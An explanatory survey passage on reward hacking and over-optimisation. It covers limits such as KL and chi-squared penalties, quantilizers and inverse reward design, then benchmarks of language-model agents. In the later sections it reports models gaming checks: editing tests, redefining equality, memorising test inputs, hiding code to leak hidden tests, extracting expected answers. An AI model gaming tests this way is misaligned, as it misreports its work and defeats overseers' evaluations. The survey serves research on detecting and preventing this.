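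Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expensive evaluations of U such as expert judgement. John Wentworth objected in a comment that this assumes the main problem is already solved, because proxies usually fail by ceasing to resemble the goal at all in new circumstances. A co-author accepted much of this. The angle gives every state and action equal weight, whereas people usually judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen. A proxy can therefore seem close to U in ordinary use but be far from it by this measure.

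Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop too soon to be useful. If the agent earns points for moving Mario to the right, its first improvements also make it more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that protected every conceivable utility, including one that changes direction at the pit, would stop before Mario learned to jump. Someone correctly replied that a bound on the angle excludes utilities so opposed to R, but the rule then depends heavily on the designer's estimate of the angle.

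### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Other limits keep the agent near a policy that the designer already trusts. The designer can penalise the agent for departing from that policy, either in the actions it chooses or in how often it visits each state. A quantilizer instead draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of what the trusted policy would do.

| Limit | Assumption behind its guarantee | Main cost |
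|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The bound on the angle is correct | Often stops while U is still rising, and needs the visit counts |
| KL penalty on actions | Errors are light-tailed and independent of U | Cheap, but can overlook a gradual drift into bad states |
| Penalty on visit counts | R and U are correlated under the trusted policy | Needs an extra network to estimate the penalty |
| Quantilizer | The trusted policy causes little hidden harm on average | Can't go far beyond the trusted policy |

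A KL penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. It can also allow a large change in behaviour over many steps, even when the divergence per step is small. Suppose the trusted policy moves left or right with equal probability, and the new policy moves right with probability 0.6. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per step, but after 1,000 steps the new policy is on average 200 places to the right, whereas the trusted policy is usually within about 32 places of the start.

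*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a medical example. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one takes similar actions but leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum improvement in U.

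### What a penalty on visit counts guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with U over the states and actions the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less U than the trusted policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes among human drivers. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed in a traffic simulator blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind them stood still.

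Let r be the correlation between R and U under the trusted policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in U ≥ (1/r) × [gain in R − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the trusted policy's. It equals the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair divided by the trusted policy's share, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

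The proof splits R into a part proportional to U and a remainder uncorrelated with U under the trusted policy. Measured in standard deviations, U has a weight of r and the remainder has a weight of √(1 − r²). Moving to the new policy changes the average of each by at most √χ². The remainder therefore contributes at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the gain in R, and the rest must come from U.

For example, let r be 0.8 and χ² be 1. If R rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the remainder accounts for at most 0.6, so U rises by at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If R rises by only 0.5, U might not rise. R can't rise by more than √χ², so U is guaranteed to rise only if the policy achieves more than 60% of the largest possible gain in R for its χ². With a correlation of 0.3, the policy has to achieve more than 95%, so weak proxies give almost no useful guarantees.

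The χ² divergence is more sensitive than KL divergence to large increases in the probability of behaviour that was very rare under the trusted policy. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.002 has a χ² of about 10 million, because it makes extreme outputs 10¹¹ times as likely. If the new policy does something that the trusted policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Keeping the guarantee therefore also rules out any useful behaviour that the trusted policy never tries.

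Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for the best penalty weight they tried.

| Task | Trusted policy | R with no limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
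| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visit counts did almost as well as training on U in glucose control, but achieved little of the possible gain in the pandemic task. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalising visit counts is the same as penalising actions, so the language model row compares only χ² with KL. The difference between those two is small, and U in that row was itself a larger reward model.

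Picking the best weight for each method required U, which a designer wouldn't have. In theory the right weight depends on r, which the designer also has to estimate. But penalties on visit counts worked well over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions.

### Limits for language models

Researchers in 2026 proposed limits that depend on more than the distance from a starting model. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. The penalty is small for the model's typical answers and large for unusual ones. If the reduced score is never above the true reward, and only slightly below it for good answers, selection no longer favours answers that the reward model overrates. This resembles the advice to guess low when a state's value is unknown, and it has the same drawback, because good but unusual answers also lose points.

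In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the direction of training. They found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Their method therefore keeps each update within a set of directions taken from clean training. On mathematical reasoning, it delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's ability. Because this is a delay, the designer must still decide when to stop training. The method also needs a clean reference to begin with.

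A limit on one kind of optimisation may not restrict another. For example, a KL penalty during training doesn't restrict later best-of-n selection with the same faulty reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares training, selection among outputs and prompt revision, and shows that the behaviour each one favours depends on where the scoring defect is. Wang and colleagues argue that designers need to both limit optimisation and reshape the reward, because weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can't withstand excessive optimisation.

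### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer considers the actions a trusted policy might take, ranks them by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted policy, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that policy might take.

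No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If R never undervalues an action, and overvalues the trusted policy's actions by at most k on average, then

average U ≥ average R − k/q.

In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the proxy overrates one disastrous plan by 100 points. If the trusted policy picks among the plans at random, k is 0.1. We also assume that the utilities of the other 999 plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

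| Fraction q | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −8.90 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −98 |

The best fraction here is about 0.45, but finding it requires knowing k. The quantilizer limits the harm but doesn't prevent it, so if the trusted policy occasionally does something catastrophic, even a tenfold increase in that risk may be too much.

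Best-of-n selection has a similar bound, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as before. With ten samples, the disastrous plan is chosen about 1% of the time, as it is with q = 0.1. Under either method, these factors multiply when the agent selects each action separately. If it quantilizes at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the agent should rank whole plans instead.

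Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only the trusted policy's average hidden harm, no other strategy offers a better guarantee, because all the harm might come from whichever action the agent favours most. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that this result depends heavily on the direction of the errors in R. If R can undervalue actions without limit but overvalues them by only a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

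Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recorded human play as the trusted behaviour. The maximising agents all exploited the proxy. One, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only in pinball.

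A trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, because it learns from a limited sample of good runs and may copy them badly. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in a newsletter from the research group Forethought.

### Treating the reward as evidence

All these limits keep R as the goal and restrict how far the agent pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats R as evidence about U. A designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the reward is strong evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

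Their inference step starts with a model of the designer. If the true utility is U, the probability that the designer writes down a particular R is proportional to

exp(β × average U of the behaviour that R produces in the training environment).

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate for U a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a designer with that utility would have chosen R.

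Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with only dirt and grass, and can choose between a reward that favours dirt and one that favours grass. The preferred terrain gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0. Both preferences are equally likely in advance, and β is 2. A designer who prefers dirt chooses the matching reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. When the robot receives the reward that favours dirt, it assigns a probability of 88% to the designer preferring dirt.

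The robot later encounters lava, which was absent in training. Suppose that in advance lava was equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. All three values would have produced the same behaviour in training, so they remain equally likely. Even if R gives lava a value of 0, the robot learns nothing from that about what lava is worth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with cautious planning on simulated maps where 5% of the terrain was lava. Agents that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while agents that used the method mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings in training, but only one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious agents went to targets that both sensors registered. The method also helped when the agent had only raw measurements and no label for lava, though much less when the reward was based on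 a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target.

The method has to work out the behaviour that many possible rewards would produce, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments. The experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of features, and assumed that designers' mistakes are random, not systematic. The candidates must also include the true utility or something close to it, as in Armstrong's proposal to average over possible utilities.

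### Planning for the worst case

A robot can know that lava might be dangerous and still cross it. Suppose a short route across lava is worth 3 plus the value of the lava, and a detour is worth 2. If the lava's value is 0 on average, a robot that maximises average utility takes the short route, just as if it had taken R literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent compare options by their worst value under any plausible utility. The lava's value could be as low as −10, which makes the short route worth −7, so the robot takes the detour.

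Such a robot also avoids lava when the lava's true reward is 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one.

Worst-case planning also depends on where each candidate utility has its zero. Suppose options A and B are worth 0 and 3 under one candidate, and 2 and 1 under another. Their worst values are 0 and 1, so the agent picks B. Adding 5 to both values under the first candidate doesn't change its ranking of the options, but the worst values become 2 and 1, so the agent picks A.

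The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. If it is the agent's present state, the agent stays where it is unless a move is no worse under every candidate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison, the typical behaviour from training worked best as the reference, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

Karwowski and colleagues solve a similar problem for all utilities within a given angle of R. They show that the policy with the best worst case maximises R minus a penalty for the part of the visit counts at right angles to R. In the unit square, with an angle of 43 degrees, this policy is (1, 0.5) if the zero point is (0, 0), and U is 0.85. If the zero point is the starting policy, the result is (1, 0.6), the same policy that early stopping gave.

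### Learning more about utility during training

Asking the designer can be better than averaging or assuming the worst. If the robot learns the value of lava before it chooses a route, it gets 2, 3 or 13 points, depending on the answer. The average is 6, compared with 3 for the robot that maximises average utility and 2 for the cautious one. Asking is therefore worth up to 3 points of delay or effort, if the answer is reliable and arrives before the robot reaches the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

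Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that uses the early-stopping rule to decide when the designer should evaluate U more closely. The agent trains on R until the next step might lower U. The designer then evaluates U, supplies a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle, and resumes training. In the square, training pauses at (1, 0.6). If the designer then finds that U penalises y, training moves down the edge instead of up it and ends at (1, 0), where U reaches its maximum of 1.

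The procedure provably ends at the best policy for U if every bound is correct and the bounds shrink to zero. It therefore suits designers who can evaluate U accurately, but only occasionally. If a designer can't evaluate U at all, the bound never shrinks, and training can't continue past the point where the rule first stopped it.

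## Testing a trained agent for divergence

A designer who can evaluate the utility U only occasionally can still check how training on the proxy reward R has affected it. The designer scores samples of the agent's output on both measures at several stages of training and plots the scores against optimisation pressure.

### Keeping a second measure out of training

The second measure must not be part of the reward, or training will raise it along with R. For a coding agent, it could be tests that the agent never sees. For a chatbot, it could be ratings from experts who have plenty of time.

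For best-of-n selection, a single batch of ratings gives the whole curve. OpenAI describes a method that considers every possible subset of n answers from the batch. Suppose a model writes four answers whose utilities, in order from the lowest R to the highest, are 1, 4, 6 and 5. Of the six possible pairs, the last answer has the higher R in three, the third answer in two and the second in one. The average U for n = 2 is therefore

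(3 × 5 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 4)/6 = 5.17.

In the same way, U is 4 for n = 1, 5.25 for n = 3 and 5 for n = 4. A real test needs many more answers, but the calculation is the same.

A gap usually opens between the proxy reward R and the designer's utility U well before U falls. With independent normal errors, for example, U keeps rising even as the gap widens. A widening gap therefore shows that the improvement in U is smaller than the increase in R. If U falls, that is a reason to go back to an earlier version of the agent.

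The start of a fall in utility can be hard to detect because curves are often flat near their peak. In the earlier example where U = R − R²/20, U drops only from 5 to 4.8 as R goes from 10 to 12. If ratings of single outputs have a standard deviation of 2, a handful would reveal a drop from 5 to 0, but the designer needs about 800 at each point before the drop from 5 to 4.8 is twice its standard error.

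Using the second measure to choose among versions also puts some optimisation pressure on it. Part of the top score among 20 versions is probably luck. Fresh ratings correct for the luck but not for a systematic flaw in the measure.

### Abrupt drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this kind in four simulated environments where they could calculate both R and U: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Each of their nine proxies either gave a goal the wrong weight, replaced it with a related quantity or measured it in only part of the environment. For each proxy, they trained agents with networks of different sizes, the largest having at least 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

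Larger networks generally achieved more R, but for five of the nine proxies they achieved less U. In four of those five cases, U dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. In a traffic task that rewarded average speed, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiment. Smaller networks let the car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Pan and colleagues call such a threshold a phase transition. They conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents can't catch every case of reward hacking.

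In glucose control, U fell without an abrupt change. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and U was based on the expected cost of treatment. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk further, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

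Network size is only one kind of optimisation pressure. Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. R and U rose together at first, but U fell as training continued. This proxy isn't one of the five for which they report a drop in U, apparently because that count is based on network size. A designer who varied only network size would have judged this proxy safe.

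Checking the correlation between the proxy reward R and the designer's utility U would not have revealed most of the problems. Pan and colleagues calculated it over 30 runs for each agent they examined. The correlation was lower late in training than early on, but it was negative for only one proxy, average speed in the merging task.

They also tried to detect bad policies without measuring U, by comparing an agent's action probabilities with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. On the pandemic policies, one detector scored 88% and another scored 45%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. The tasks had only 10 to 23 policies each, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that unusual actions are an unreliable sign of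 lost utility.

### Curves for over-optimisation

Human ratings are too expensive to measure such curves in detail for language models, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers for each proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

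The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how soon the decline begins. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and returns to zero when the divergence reaches 25. Halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25.

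Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so the fit at large n was a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but the peak came at nearly the same KL divergence. This differs from the pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulators, where larger networks often did more harm, though Gao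 and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not raise the gold score. The penalty therefore worked much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

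*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues report that the decline could begin before training had finished one pass through the data.

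Collecting new feedback during training should postpone the decline. If each of k rounds of training uses a new reward model and covers the same distance, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments in which retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

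Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, based on a model in which the utilities of answers are independent and normally distributed. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The gain in U is therefore limited to

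√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations,

however hard the designer optimises. With p = 0.01, raising M from 100,000 to a million raises the limit only from about 3.9 to 4.5. A separate limit of √(2 × KL divergence) also applies, so a divergence well above ln(pM) brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy model, ln M fitted about as well. The experiments used the gold score to find each peak, so they show how much a designer could gain by stopping at the right point, but not how to find that point without a gold score.

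Testing the reward model alone cannot replace these curves. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. Wang and colleagues describe a later counterexample. Reward models that reasoned before scoring did better on held-out comparisons, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy was trained on their scores.

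### When the second measure is itself a proxy

The gold score is only a stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and human intent, and they warn that reward models tend to share errors. If the gold model and the proxy give the same answers scores that are too high, the gold score can keep rising while U falls.

Suppose R is quality plus length, the second measure is quality plus half the length, and U is quality minus a fifth of the length.

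| Stage | Quality | Length | R | Second measure | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| End | 2 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

Between the middle and the end, both measures rise while U loses everything it had gained. This is a realistic danger because human raters often prefer longer answers, and reward models learn that preference from them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses GPT-4's preferences as its second measure. Its curves therefore show when GPT-4 stops preferring the trained model's answers, which may not be when the answers get worse for people.

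Direct human judgement can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Checking whether the ball moved with the hand would have revealed the problem, but collecting more ratings from the same viewpoint would not. A second measure is most useful when its errors have a different source from those of R. Disagreement between the two measures means that at least one is wrong, though both can be wrong even when they agree.

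### Language models and automatic tests

For coding agents, R is often the share of automated tests that a program passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) exposed exploitation by changing tests to contradict the written task. In one counting problem, the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so any program that passed had violated the instructions.

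ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A model could pass the altered tests only by violating the task's instructions. With one expected result changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the shorter problems. With a contradictory check added alongside the original, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test or counted how often the test had called it, and some redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

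Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often models cheated. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, an option to ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on the unaltered tasks. These rates don't show how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, which it can also pass by solving the problem.

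*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in a variety of tasks instead of making the tasks impossible. A program can then check whether an agent has used one of the loopholes. This check requires no judgement about the agent's behaviour, but it covers only the planted loopholes.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests in 30 large programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. For a database, visible tests check commands such as SELECT and JOIN separately, while hidden tests combine them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Further attempts to improve the code didn't remove the gap and sometimes widened it.

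Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that made honest mistakes in combining commands while building a database would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Such mistakes may partly explain why the gap was smaller for stronger models, even though Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more.

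A good score on the second measure can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without training on the task, leading models collected high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the task.

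### Training with the true reward withheld

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) could track both R and U during training because their task has an exact answer. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number and write the expression in a program file. R is 1 if the test in a second file passes, and U is 1 if the expression correctly solves the original problem. The model can edit both files, so it can also change the target or make the test accept anything.

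Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on R. Two learned to cheat, and the others improved at the real task. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and gave them about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. Several of the models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One ended up cheating on 96% of problems, although another of similar size hardly cheated at all. In the models that learned to cheat, R rose while U collapsed, and some of these models abandoned correct methods they had been using.

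Khalifa and colleagues included this loophole because several groups had reported the same kind of test tampering in real training environments. One of their examples is Anthropic's 2025 study of production training, by MacDiarmid and others. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) borrows two methods from that study for teaching models about loopholes before reinforcement learning. One describes the loopholes in the prompt, and the other trains the model on synthetic documents about them.

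The experiment then trains four models for 500 steps on programming problems, using a leaky evaluator for the reward and a strict one only for auditing. The audit compares the two evaluators' pass rates. For example, if the leaky evaluator passed 80% of programs and the strict one passed 50%, at least 30% of programs would have passed only because of the leak.

### Exploitation and decline

To show that U rose and then fell, the designer has to measure it at several levels of optimisation pressure, including some before the peak. Finding an exploit isn't enough, because the agent may have used it from the start, or it may affect so few tasks that U is still rising.

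| Study | Second measure | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Exact true reward in a simulator | Exploitation, lower U in larger networks for five proxies, and a rise and fall over training in Riverraid |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | A rise and fall in the gold score |
| Zhong and colleagues | Contradiction between task and tests | Exploitation only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hidden tests | A gap between R and U, with some clear exploits |
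| Khalifa and colleagues | Exact check of the answer | Exploitation, and a fall in U during training in some models |

The clearest evidence of a rise and fall thus comes from a video game and from a model used in place of human judgement. The evidence of exploitation by language models is more direct, because a pass on a contradictory test or a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is hard to interpret in any other way.

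### One model, three scores

Exploitation can make even a simple score ambiguous. In June 2026 the research group METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks.

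METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depends on how the cheating counts:

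| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing four times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the designer excludes the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so the task is within the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

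How to score cheating depends on what the designer wants to know. A designer who wants finished work should count it as failure, because the model hasn't done the task. But this may underestimate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but for several of METR's long tasks no attempts remained. Counting cheating as success treats the proxy reward R as if it were the designer's utility U.

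METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR might become more concerned if later models cheat much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could push the model to conceal its intentions.
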